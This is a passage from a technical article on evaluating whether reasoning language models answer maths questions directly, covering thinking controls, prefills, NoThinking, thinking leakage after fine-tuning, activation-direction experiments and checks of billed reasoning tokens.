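A more sensitive measure can also detect differences that hardly affect the answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math gave the correct first token an average probability of 0.356 on the original questions and 0.269 on the altered ones, with $C$ above 0.998. Its accuracy was 34.0% and 32.4% respectively, with $C$ at 0.52. The model probably retained some trace of the original questions, but this rarely determined its answer.

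Probabilities also depend on how the evaluator writes the answer. A model that leans towards "0.5" gives "1/2" a low probability, although both are correct. Whole numbers mostly avoid this problem. The limits of closed services are harder to avoid. Lan and colleagues could use all four measures on the Qwen models but only accuracy and consistency on the GPT models, so open and closed models can be compared only on the answers they write.

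## Models whose thinking cannot be switched off

A prefill or a digits-only rule controls the reply but has no effect on a reasoning block before the reply. The evaluator has to turn thinking off separately, and the makers of some of the strongest current models offer no way to do that. On an open-weight model, the evaluator can usually empty or close the block by hand. With a closed model, the evaluator has to either exclude the model or report a score that isn't quite a direct-answer score.

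### What the makers allow

The table sorts models by the lowest setting available.

| Lowest setting | Models |
|---|---|
| Thinking off | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Minimal | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Low | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, the gpt-5-codex models, gpt-oss |
| Always on | GPT-5 Pro, the R1 distillations (smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model) |

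Only the top row supports a no-reasoning condition by itself. Minimal and low effort reduce reasoning but don't rule it out, so the model may still think on some or all questions.

OpenAI's effort settings change from one release to the next. As of early October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels, from `low` to `max`, and does not include `none`. GPT-6.1 Sol also starts at `low`, while GPT-6.1 Terra accepts `none`. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page, GPT-5.1 does not reason at `none`, earlier models don't accept `none`, and GPT-5 Pro runs only at `high`. A personal blog post, maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), gives the lowest settings of GPT-5.5 and the gpt-5-codex models.

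The default reasoning setting also differs between models. It is none for GPT-5.1 but medium for GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, so an evaluator who leaves the setting out of the request disables reasoning only in GPT-5.1.

Lei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on GSM8K with its reasoning setting at "none", and every reply passed their answer-only check. The check also fails any reply with reported reasoning, so this result is some evidence that the setting turns reasoning off. That evidence depends on the provider reporting reasoning correctly, which a later section discusses.

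By contrast, none of Gemini 3 Flash's replies passed that check at the minimal setting, which Lei and colleagues treat as near-off. The strict instruction raised Gemini's accuracy by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH, while GPT-5.4's fell sharply on both. Part of the rise is probably due to formatting, because Gemini often left out the answer box and the instruction may have made it do so less often. But if the instruction had also stopped Gemini from reasoning, its accuracy should have fallen on at least one of the two benchmarks.

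Even the name of the setting can be unreliable. In *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected "minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash and listed "none" as a valid value. That is one user's experience, and Google may since have fixed it. An evaluator who switched to "none" would still have to check whether the model had stopped thinking.

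The same caution applies to a new release from any maker. Redwood Research got immediate answers from Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show that a later Claude model can run without thinking. The evaluator should look up the thinking control for the exact model, then send a few trial questions and check the reported reasoning tokens. Some of these questions should be hard, because a model that answers an easy problem immediately may still think about a competition problem.

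### Editing the thinking block of an open model

In a typical open reasoning model, a marker opens the thinking block, the reasoning follows, and another marker closes the block before the reply begins. Anyone who runs the weights can write part of this text for the model, just as with a prefill. There are three common versions:

- An empty block has the opening and closing markers with nothing between them.
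- A finished block has one sentence between the markers, announcing that the thinking is over.
- A capped block lets the model reason for a set number of tokens, after which the software inserts the closing marker.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, note that Qwen3's official switch for turning off thinking changes the template only by adding an empty thinking block. They forced the same kind of block on models without such a switch, including the R1 distillations. Qwen's developers trained Qwen3 to reply after an empty block, but a model that always thinks has probably seen few of them.

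Kou and colleagues studied language, not maths. A typical item gives the sentence "Some boys play" and asks whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They measured how often a model chose the "not all" reading, with and without thinking. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, full thinking lowered that share by 50 percentage points compared with a forced-empty thinking block, so emptying the block can have a large effect on a model that normally always thinks.

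Small differences in how the evaluator empties the thinking block may also matter. In Qwen3-8B, full thinking lowered the "not all" reading by 28.2 points compared with the official switch, and by 39.7 points compared with a forced-empty block. Those two baselines should have been nearly the same condition, yet they differ by 11.5 points. Some of that gap may be noise, since the 95% interval around the 28.2 runs from 16.7 to 41.0, and the baselines differed by only 3.1 points for the word "or". The gap is still a good reason to keep the inserted text identical across runs, including its line breaks, and to publish it with the score.

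### NoThinking replies contain written solutions

The best-known use of a finished thinking block is NoThinking, a method that Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They fill the block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", close it, and let the model continue. NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on two theorem-proving benchmarks while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens, and it did better than thinking on competition maths when both had a small token budget.

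It would be easy to read these as direct-answer scores, and they aren't. The paper includes a full NoThinking reply to an AIME problem, which asks for $xy$ when $x$ and $y$ are both greater than 1 and

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10$$

The prompt included an instruction to write the answer "directly without any thinking process", but the model wrote a solution after the closed block. It moved the exponents to the front to get $\log_x y = 10/x$ and $\log_y x = 5/(2y)$. Since these logarithms are reciprocals, $10/x = 2y/5$, so $xy = 25$. The reply was 373 tokens long, compared with 6,099 for the same problem with thinking on.

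NoThinking removes the long search that a reasoning model normally does first but leaves the worked solution that follows. Ma and colleagues describe it as a way to skip to the final solution, and they used it to test whether the search is worth the extra computation. Its name leads people to mistake it for a no-reasoning condition. The theorem-proving benchmarks couldn't have given direct-answer scores anyway, because the required answer is a proof.

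Reply lengths support the same conclusion for other models. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried a similar sentence on two smaller R1 distillations that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, no-thinking sentence | Average length, no-thinking sentence |
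|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 86.7% | 260 tokens |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 82.8% | 729 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 56.0% | 27.7% | 3,546 tokens |

An AIME answer takes at most three tokens, so replies that average 3,546 tokens contain much more than the answer. The GSM8K accuracy is also far too high for direct answers from a model of this size. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, scored only about 34% on open-ended maths under the prefill.

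To get direct answers from a model like this, the evaluator has to control both the thinking block and the reply. On the pen problem, the evaluator supplies an empty thinking block, prefills the reply with `The answer is \boxed{`, and then restricts decoding to digits.

### Models that start thinking again

A model can also resume its usual long reasoning in the reply despite the closed block, which Zhang and colleagues call Continue-Thinking. This happened much more often on hard problems. It occurred in 42.6% of replies on AIME 2024, 22.2% on AMC 2023, 19.7% on OlympiadBench and 9.4% on MATH500.

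To measure how much the resumed thinking helped, they sampled 256 replies to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was correct. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the model solved 86.4% of problems with thinking on and 84.98% with the no-thinking sentence. The second figure fell to 74.98% when they excluded the replies that had resumed thinking.

Most of that fall came from AIME 2024, where the score dropped from 73.33% to 46.66%, or from 22 to 14 of the 30 problems. For the eight problems that made up the difference, the model had started thinking again in every correct reply.

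Some of the drop may be a side effect of the method. Removing 42.6% of the AIME replies leaves an average of about 147 attempts per problem, and fewer attempts mean fewer chances to be right. The problems on which the model resumed thinking most often also lost the most attempts. So the drop overstates how much the resumed thinking helped, though this probably doesn't explain the entire loss of eight problems out of 22.

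The rates also understate how often the no-reasoning condition failed, because Zhang and colleagues did not count replies that gave a short worked solution, like the one for $xy = 25$, without returning to long deliberation. The 9.4% on MATH500 is therefore a minimum, and the true share of replies with written steps is probably close to 100%.

The exact text may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues print the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking." with no closing marker after it. If they used it in that form, a model could keep thinking inside the open block. An evaluator should always include the closing marker after the sentence.

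Preventing the model from writing the opening marker again is a weak fix, since the model can still reason in plain text. A prefilled answer is much more reliable, because any resumed thinking then comes after the answer that the evaluator scores. Developers can train a model to resume thinking on hard problems, or not to, so rates of resumed thinking may be quite different in newer models.

### Capping the block

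A cap lets the model think for a limited number of tokens. Ma and colleagues set the limit through the maximum reply length. If the model is still thinking when it reaches the limit, their software inserts the closing marker and the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer at once. With a limit of 700 tokens on AMC 2023, capped thinking scored 28.9% and NoThinking scored 51.3%. NoThinking probably did better because it spent its tokens on a solution, while in most capped replies the model was still searching for one when it ran out of tokens.

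A score measured with a cap on reasoning is the accuracy of forced answers after partial reasoning, so it doesn't meet any definition of a no-reasoning condition. It becomes a direct-answer test only when the cap is zero. The model's context then contains an empty, closed thinking block followed by the prefilled words "Final Answer:".

The wording of the stop seems to matter less than the length of the cap. Qwen3's own stop phrase mentions limited time, and Kou and colleagues worried that this might affect the answer, so they also ran a version that inserted only the closing marker. At a cap of 1,024 tokens, the two versions lowered Qwen3-8B's "not all" readings by 21.8 and 24.4 points.

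Changing the length of the thinking had a much larger effect. With the stop phrase, a cap of 128 tokens raised the "not all" reading by 37.2 points over no thinking, a cap of 512 raised it by 5.1, and a cap of 1,024 lowered it by 21.8. It isn't clear whether the effect on maths accuracy can also reverse as thinking gets longer, but Su and colleagues' truncated chains, which often scored lower than no chain at all, suggest that it can.

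### Reporting a model that has no off setting

Evaluators can't make any of these edits to closed models, so Ma and colleagues excluded those models from their tests. An evaluator who wants to assess GPT-6 Astra's direct answers has five options, and each biases the result.

Leaving out models whose thinking cannot be switched off keeps each score in the table valid but biases the table as a whole, because the missing models are not a random sample. They include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most capable model, so a chart of direct-answer ability over time would stop just before it. A reader could then conclude that latent computation had levelled off, when the evaluator had only lost the ability to measure it.

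**Reporting the lowest setting under its own label** lets the evaluation include the model, as Lei and colleagues did for Gemini 3 Flash. Any remaining reasoning will usually raise the score, so the result overstates direct-answer ability and understates how much thinking helps. The size of the error is unknown and can differ between makers, because Google's minimal setting and OpenAI's low setting may not allow the same amount of reasoning. Adding the average number of reasoning tokens to the label, as in "GPT-6 Astra, low effort, 140 reasoning tokens per reply" (an invented figure), is better still because it shows readers roughly how far the condition was from zero reasoning.

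**Keeping only replies with zero reported reasoning tokens** is likely to make the test easier than the original. The remaining replies do seem to be direct answers, but a model at low effort probably skips reasoning more often on easy questions, just as the R1 distillations resumed reasoning more often on hard ones.

The size of the bias is simple to work out. For item $i$, let $r_i$ be the chance that the model replies without reasoning and $d_i$ its accuracy when it does. Writing $\bar r$ and $\bar d$ for the averages over all items, the expected score on the kept replies is about

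$$S_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i d_i}{\sum_i r_i} = \bar d + \frac{\text{Cov}(r,d)}{\bar r}$$

The evaluator wants to measure $\bar d$. If the model tends to skip reasoning on items it can answer directly, the covariance is positive and the kept score overestimates $\bar d$.

Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Without reasoning, the model would get 60% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones right, so its true direct accuracy is 35%. It skips reasoning on only 90 of the easy items and 50 of the hard ones.

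| How the evaluator scores the test | Correct | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item, if the model never reasoned | 70 | 200 | 35.0% |
| Only the zero-token replies | 59 | 140 | 42.1% |
| Replies with reasoning count as wrong | 59 | 200 | 29.5% |
| Replies with reasoning count as right | 119 | 200 | 59.5% |

Counting replies with reasoning as wrong, as Redwood Research did for Gemini 3 Pro, makes the score a lower limit on direct accuracy, which is more useful than a figure that is too high by an unknown amount. But a model that reasons on most items will score close to zero, however good its direct answers would have been. I would publish the bottom two rows together, since the true figure must lie between them if the token counts are right.

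Repeated attempts can remove part of the bias. The evaluator asks each question several times at a temperature above zero, averages the scores of the replies that used no reasoning tokens within each question, and then averages over questions, so that easy and hard questions count equally. In the example, this would bring the score back to about 35%. The method can't score a question where the model reasons on every attempt, and the evaluator should report how many such questions there were. It also can't correct for a model that skips reasoning only on attempts where it would get the answer right without it.

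Comparing two models this way needs extra care because each model's kept replies come from a different set of questions. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to questions that both answered without reasoning, but those are likely to be easier still.

**Measuring accuracy at several small budgets** gives a curve instead of a single doubtful score. Extending that curve back to zero tokens can give a badly wrong estimate of direct accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' results on AIME 2024, the majority answer over many capped replies scored 53.33% with a cap of 4,000 tokens and 13.33% with a cap of 1,200. A straight line through those two points gives an impossible score of about −4% at zero tokens.

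Smaller budgets would shorten the extrapolation to zero but not necessarily make it more reliable, because Kou and colleagues' results changed direction sharply. On easy maths, working as short as the pen problem's may also fit within even the smallest budget, in which case every point on the curve allows full reasoning. On an open model, the evaluator can measure the zero point directly with an empty thinking block and a prefill. A closed model with only effort levels has no such point, so the curve should stop at the lowest level measured.

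**Testing a related model whose thinking can be switched off** gives a direct-answer score, but for the wrong model. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts the `none` setting and GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't, but OpenAI presents Sol as having near-Astra performance, so Terra's score probably understates what Sol could do. The prefill results for Qwen3 showed that size alone can matter a lot within a model family.

Matching the size isn't enough either. Ma and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 distillation, made by training Qwen-32B further, with Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and architecture. Even with its thinking block closed, the R1 distillation did much better on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Both models could write out solutions, so this was not a test of direct answers, but it shows that training for reasoning changes what a model can do with the thinking block closed.

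## Models whose no-thinking mode still reasons after training

A hybrid model learns its no-thinking mode in training, and both modes use the same weights. Behaviour from the thinking mode often appears in the no-thinking mode, which researchers call thinking leakage. Further training can make this leakage much worse. A new version of a model can then score 20 or 30 points higher with thinking off, and much of the gain can come from longer written reasoning.

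### How one set of weights learns two modes

Developers usually train a hybrid model on two kinds of example. In one, the prompt contains a control token that selects thinking mode, and the target reply has a long reasoning trace before the answer. In the other, the token selects no-thinking mode, and the target is an ordinary short solution. Training makes each target more probable after its prompt. The control token is only a small part of the input, so the model has to learn from examples how much it should change the reply.

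Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B's thinking and no-thinking modes on AIME24, the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The model scored 24% with 4,062 tokens on average in no-thinking mode, and 63% with 11,394 tokens in thinking mode. Its replies contained 184 reflection words (such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively") in no-thinking mode and 12,184 in thinking mode. Turning thinking off therefore removed nearly all of the reflection words but only about two thirds of the text.

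They then had gpt-oss-20b judge replies from three sizes of Qwen3. It found reasoning outside the thinking block in 92 to 100% of the no-thinking replies. This is weak evidence of leakage, because a model that never learned to think would also write out its solution. The one prompt they print in full also begins by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained three versions of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each, one on only thinking examples, one on only no-thinking examples, and one on a mixture. The table compares the no-thinking and mixture versions on MATH500 in no-thinking mode.

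| Training examples | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words in all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-thinking only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Mixture | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The mixture raised the model's no-thinking accuracy by 24 points because the model was reasoning in that mode. An evaluator who saw only the accuracies would mistake this for better direct answering. The leakage went one way, since the mixed version's thinking mode scored 86.1%, almost the same as the 86.7% of the version trained only on thinking examples. The leakage also varied by benchmark, and on AIME24 the mixed version's no-thinking replies averaged only 854 tokens.

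Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples give a stronger training signal, which overwhelms the signal to keep no-thinking replies short. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with their other results. Leakage fell when they used more data, raised the share of no-thinking examples, or trained on thinking examples first and added the no-thinking ones later.

Their final recipe combined 140,000 examples with this two-stage order. On MATH500, it cut no-thinking replies from 1,086 to 586 tokens while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On MMLU-STEM, the science and maths part of MMLU, it cut them from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The MMLU-STEM results don't support their claim that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes. The older recipe's 81% probably depended on reasoning that leaked into its no-thinking replies.

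### Adding and removing a direction

In September 2026, *Thinking Leakage* examined what happens when developers take a finished hybrid model and train it further in no-thinking mode only. The study covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, and three training methods:

- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several replies to each question, reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it.
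- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce reasoning traces from another source.
- Self-distillation trains the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself.

The researchers tested each version on 120 competition problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT February 2025 and HMMT November 2025, with 16 attempts per problem.

To separate the two modes, they looked at activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over the original model's thinking replies, did the same for its no-thinking replies, and subtracted:

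$$v = \bar h_{\text{think}} - \bar h_{\text{no-think}}$$

The vector $v$ points from the no-thinking state to the thinking state. If further training changes the average no-thinking activation from $\bar h_{\text{no-think}}$ to $\bar h'_{\text{no-think}}$, the drift towards thinking is

$$d = \frac{(\bar h'_{\text{no-think}} - \bar h_{\text{no-think}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for the original no-thinking mode and 1 for the original thinking mode. In Qwen3-8B, 500 steps of GRPO moved the no-thinking average by about two thirds of the distance between the modes, mostly along $v$, while the thinking average moved by only a tenth of it.

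This drift could be a side effect of learning better mathematics. To test whether it affected the model's replies, the researchers added a multiple of $v$ to the original model's activations at every token of a no-thinking reply, without changing any weights. They also subtracted $d \cdot v$ from a further-trained model's activations to cancel the drift. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with reflection words and similar markers counted per 1,000 tokens.

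| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no-thinking | 17.8% | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| Original, no-thinking, $2v$ added | 45.1% | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| After GRPO, no-thinking | 47.2% | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| After GRPO, no-thinking, drift removed | 34.9% | 6,991 | 6.5 |
| Original, thinking | 55.7% | 17,782 | 18.3 |

Across the three models, adding the direction at the best dose recovered 92 to 110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained version. Removing the drift eliminated 54.5% of the gain on average.

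### The leakage ratio

That second result leads to a measure that the study calls the leakage ratio, the share of a gain that disappears when the drift is removed:

$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{drift removed}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy in no-thinking mode. For Qwen3-8B after GRPO, it is (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8), or 42%. The researchers examined 15 trained versions and calculated the range over the nine that had gained accuracy and drifted towards thinking. It runs from 42% to 79%. Leaving out the other six doesn't flatter the result much, since none of them gained more than 4 points.

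A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a lot of leakage. A self-distilled version of Qwen3-8B has the 79% ratio, but it lost 12.1 points when the drift was removed, about the same as the GRPO version's 12.3. Its ratio is higher because its total gain was only 15.3 points.

It is also the least trustworthy figure, because removing the drift can damage a model's writing. The share of the self-distilled version's replies that got stuck in repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2%. To check for this, the researchers kept only replies that ended normally, and 91% of the accuracy loss remained. But the accuracies reported for this check match the average of each model's best version, where repetition stayed below 7%, so the check probably doesn't cover the self-distilled version.

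They also ran controls with a random direction and with a reference direction, which points from the no-thinking replies towards the solutions that the model writes after it finishes thinking. Removing the drift along either one changed the accuracy of each model's best version by at most 1.7 points, whereas removing it along $v$ lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

The random-direction result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers subtracted only as much as training had moved the model along each direction, and training barely moves a model along a random one. On the two Qwen models, they subtracted almost nothing along either control direction. On MiniCPM, training had moved the model about half as far along the reference direction as along $v$, so that control was a meaningful test, and accuracy didn't fall.

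The controls for adding a direction are stronger. Adding the reference direction to the original Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy from 17.8% to 15.9%, while adding $v$ at the same multiple raised it to 33.5%. The reference vector was longer than $v$, so the lack of improvement can't be due to adding a smaller vector.

### The same leakage in reinforcement learning

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion a month later with different tests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with GRPO in no-thinking mode and tested them on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while its replies grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and the average number of reflection words per reply rose from 1.3 to 13. Before the training, it scored 74% on the same problems in thinking mode.

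In their main test, the trained Qwen3-8B generated a reply while the original model processed the same text. At every token and in every layer but the last, they replaced an eight-dimensional subspace of the trained model's 4,096-dimensional activations with the original model's values. They chose this subspace to capture how the original model's activations differ between its two modes. The swap lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the swap removed 75% of the gain from training. Swapping a random eight-dimensional subspace had almost no effect, and swapping the eight dimensions with the most variation removed 22% of the gain.

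Each condition had only 180 replies, so the 75% is imprecise. It also depends on how much of the activations the researchers replace. When they swapped only the average direction between the modes, they removed 22% of the gain. *Thinking Leakage* got 42% for the same model and training method, with one direction at one layer and a different set of problems. A leakage ratio is therefore only a rough estimate of how much of a gain is leaked thinking, and ratios from different studies aren't comparable.

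Another of their tests gives stronger evidence that the no-thinking mode still reasons. They multiplied the weight changes from training by a constant, without any more training. With the changes tripled, no-thinking accuracy reached 72%, close to the thinking mode's 74%. In 51% of those replies, the model also wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. Across all the scaled versions that did this, the marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the reply, compared with 92% in thinking mode. Learning better short solutions would not explain why the model writes this marker.

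Zhu and colleagues also found why the no-thinking mode starts to reason so easily. In Qwen3, an empty thinking block only four tokens long selects this mode. The model reads those tokens through its attention heads, the parts of the network that let one token draw on earlier ones. When they stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from reading it, the original Qwen3-8B's activations moved 78% of the way to its thinking state. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved them 3%. Much of the drift from GRPO also passes through the heads that attend most to the block, and copying the output of just one of them from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the drift.

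GRPO rewards only correct answers, but it seems to favour thinking because replies that resemble thinking are correct slightly more often. Zhu and colleagues sampled replies from the original model in groups of five to the same question, as GRPO does, and found that the correct replies in a group resembled thinking a little more than the wrong ones. A single training step on these replies moved the model towards its thinking state, while a step with the rewards shuffled within each group moved it slightly the other way. The difference was small, but many such steps could produce the drift.

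### Separate parts for separate modes

If the modes mix because they share weights, giving each mode some weights of its own should help separate them. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two copies of the feed-forward part, one for each mode. The last control token in the prompt selects which copy to use for the whole reply. Thinking examples therefore never change the no-thinking copy during training, though both modes still share the attention part. The model has about two thirds more parameters but needs the same compute per token.

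They compared this design with the training-only recipe from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, starting both from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table shows the no-thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Training only | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.3%, 8,665 tokens | 44.7%, 4,101 tokens |
| MATH500 | 83.3%, 1,040 tokens | 82.4%, 702 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.0%, 2,514 tokens | 45.9%, 736 tokens |

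Most consistently, the new design gets about the same accuracy with much shorter text. Accuracy rose only on AIME24, and that gain is uncertain because the benchmark has 30 problems. Reflection words on AIME24 fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per reply. The no-thinking training examples contained no reflection words, so this count may fall further than the reasoning does.

Some leakage remained. It was lowest when the design started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, and higher for both Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared attention part retains reasoning patterns from earlier training. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that attention heads carry the mode signal, though neither team tested separate attention parts.

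The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already wrote out long reasoning before any of this training, although its developers released it as a non-thinking model. It scored 63.3% on AIME24, with replies averaging 9,932 tokens. An evaluator who chose it to avoid thinking would have got more written reasoning than from the no-thinking mode of many hybrid models.

### Unlocked ability or returned thinking

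Researchers disagree about how to interpret a higher no-thinking score after training. According to *Thinking Leakage*, an earlier study by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (a different team from the one above) saw a related effect in Qwen3-4B and took it as evidence that training had unlocked a latent ability to reason. The objection is that a hybrid model's reasoning was already available by turning thinking on, so recovering it in the no-thinking mode adds nothing to what the model can do.

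The evidence favours this objection when the claim is about the model's best performance. None of the interventions made the no-thinking mode more accurate than the original thinking mode. Adding $v$ to the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, just below the thinking mode's 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues' scaled versions also fell just short of the thinking mode.

However, the trained model uses tokens more efficiently. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B reached about 85% of its thinking mode's accuracy with about half the tokens. The original model with $v$ added used 14,587 tokens and scored slightly lower than the trained model, which used 9,293. That is an improvement for someone paying by the token, even if the reasoning came from the thinking mode.

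The gain that remains after removing the drift is harder to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, the three training methods gained similar amounts through the drift (12 to 15 points), but the remainder was 17.1 points for GRPO, 8.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.2 for self-distillation. The remainder may include new skill. It may also include leakage that a single direction doesn't capture, which is quite likely given the larger effect of the eight-dimensional swap. Running the original thinking mode at several token limits would help settle this by showing whether the trained model beats it at equal length.

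All of these studies let the models write out solutions in no-thinking mode, so neither reading is about latent computation. Path-Lock Expert scored 82.4% on MATH500 with 702 tokens per reply, while Qwen3-4B scored about 19% on open-ended maths when a prefill made it answer first. Nobody measured bare answers before and after the training, so a model that gained 29 points in these tests may or may not have got better at direct answers.

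### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose a developer updates a model and its no-thinking score on competition problems rises from 18% to 47%. The new version may solve problems better or only write more, so the evaluator also has to compare the amount and kind of reasoning in the two versions' replies. The explicit inference rate can't distinguish the versions on open-ended maths, because it is close to 100% for both if nothing restricts the reply.

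Reply length can be a misleading measure of how much a model reasons in no-thinking mode. After GRPO, MiniCPM4.1-8B's no-thinking replies got shorter, from 10,268 to 8,812 tokens on average, but their reasoning markers nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.3 per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 18.0% to 43.6%. The original model got stuck in repetition in 31.7% of its replies, compared with 1.6% after training. Those loops inflated its average length, and removing them probably accounts for some of the accuracy gain.

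Average reply length also depends on the set-up. Qwen3-4B's no-thinking replies to AIME24 averaged 4,636 tokens in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* and 12,506 in *Path-Lock Expert*, two papers by largely the same group. A higher token limit would explain the gap if a few replies loop until they reach the limit. Evaluators should therefore run both versions with the same prompt and limit, and report the median length and the share of replies that loop or hit the limit.

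Models use different reflection words, so a count of them needs a list suited to the model. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models favour words such as "wait" and "perhaps", while MiniCPM4.1-8B more often writes "since", "suppose" and "recall". *Thinking Leakage* reports that MiniCPM used the Qwen words about 5 times per 1,000 words and its own about 19 times, so a list made for Qwen would have missed most of its reflection words. The evaluator can build a list from each model's thinking-mode replies, combine the lists, and count those words in both models' replies.

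If the model's output text changed along with its score, the evaluator can report the new score as accuracy with written solutions, next to the change in length and markers. To test whether direct answers improved, the evaluator has to give the versions from before and after training the same prefill or digits-only rule and score the first answer.

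## Checking for reasoning that the evaluator cannot see

A closed service can reason out of sight and return only an answer, such as "66". Hidden reasoning uses tokens, takes time, and lets a model solve problems that it should fail when it answers immediately. An outside evaluator can look for each of these effects.

### Token counts in the usage record

Most services send a usage record with each reply. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes one from OpenAI's o4-mini for a problem about a ship. The record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 are reasoning tokens, leaving 326 for the visible answer.

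The provider's reported count of reasoning tokens is the most direct evidence of hidden reasoning that an outsider can get. If the count is above zero, the model reasoned and the reply breaks the no-reasoning condition. A count of zero is weaker evidence because only the provider can verify it. The evaluator should record a missing count as unknown, not as zero.

Using a gateway such as OpenRouter adds another party to trust. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits which found that commercial gateways had silently substituted models and made billing errors of up to 62.8%. In the paper's own tests, 7 of 15 services behaved as though they were secretly lengthening replies, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Such an instruction could override the evaluator's instruction to give only the answer. For a score that matters,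 the evaluator should send requests directly to the model's developer.

The evaluator can also compare the number of billed output tokens with the length of the visible text, without knowing the model's tokeniser. In the usual tokenisers, every token covers at least one byte, so a plain reply can't contain more tokens than bytes. The reply `\boxed{66}` takes at most 10 tokens, and hidden reasoning usually takes far more. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, told Qwen3-4B-Thinking not to reason on 500 GSM8K questions, and it still generated an average of 575 tokens per reply. When they closed its thinking block by hand in a smaller test, the median was 6 tokens.

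### Three visible tokens and 210 billed

Suppose the reply to the pen problem is "66." and the service bills 210 output tokens. The text is three bytes long, so it accounts for at most three tokens and leaves at least 207 unexplained. Even at one token per character, the 25-character working for the problem would fit into that gap about eight times. The right conclusion depends on the rest of the usage record.

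| The rest of the usage record | Reading |
|---|---|
| 207 reasoning tokens | The model reasoned, and the reply breaks the condition. |
| 0 reasoning tokens, and another category accounts for the 207 | The excess may have nothing to do with reasoning. |
| 0 reasoning tokens, and nothing accounts for the 207 | The excess is unexplained, and the evaluator should treat the reply as a violation until a test explains it. |
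| No reasoning count | The same, and the evaluator should look for another route to the model that reports one. |

The case in the second row could occur. The o4-mini record has separate entries for audio tokens and for rejected predictions (text that the caller proposed in advance and the model didn't use). Tool calls can also add output that doesn't appear in the reply.

A simple test helps with the two unexplained cases. The evaluator asks the same service, with the same settings, to reply with the number 66, and then asks a much harder maths question with a two-digit answer. If the service bills about 210 tokens each time, the excess is probably a fixed overhead. If it bills 5 tokens for copying the number, 210 for the pen problem and 1,500 for the hard question, the excess grows with difficulty, and hidden reasoning is by far the most likely cause.

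When a service bills 3 tokens for a three-token reply, the bill is consistent with a direct answer. The provider could still have left reasoning tokens out of the count, but a company that charges by the token loses money by doing so. A mistake is more plausible, such as a gateway that reports only the tokens it passed on. Services that charge a flat fee have less incentive to count every token.

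### Summaries, encrypted fields and response time

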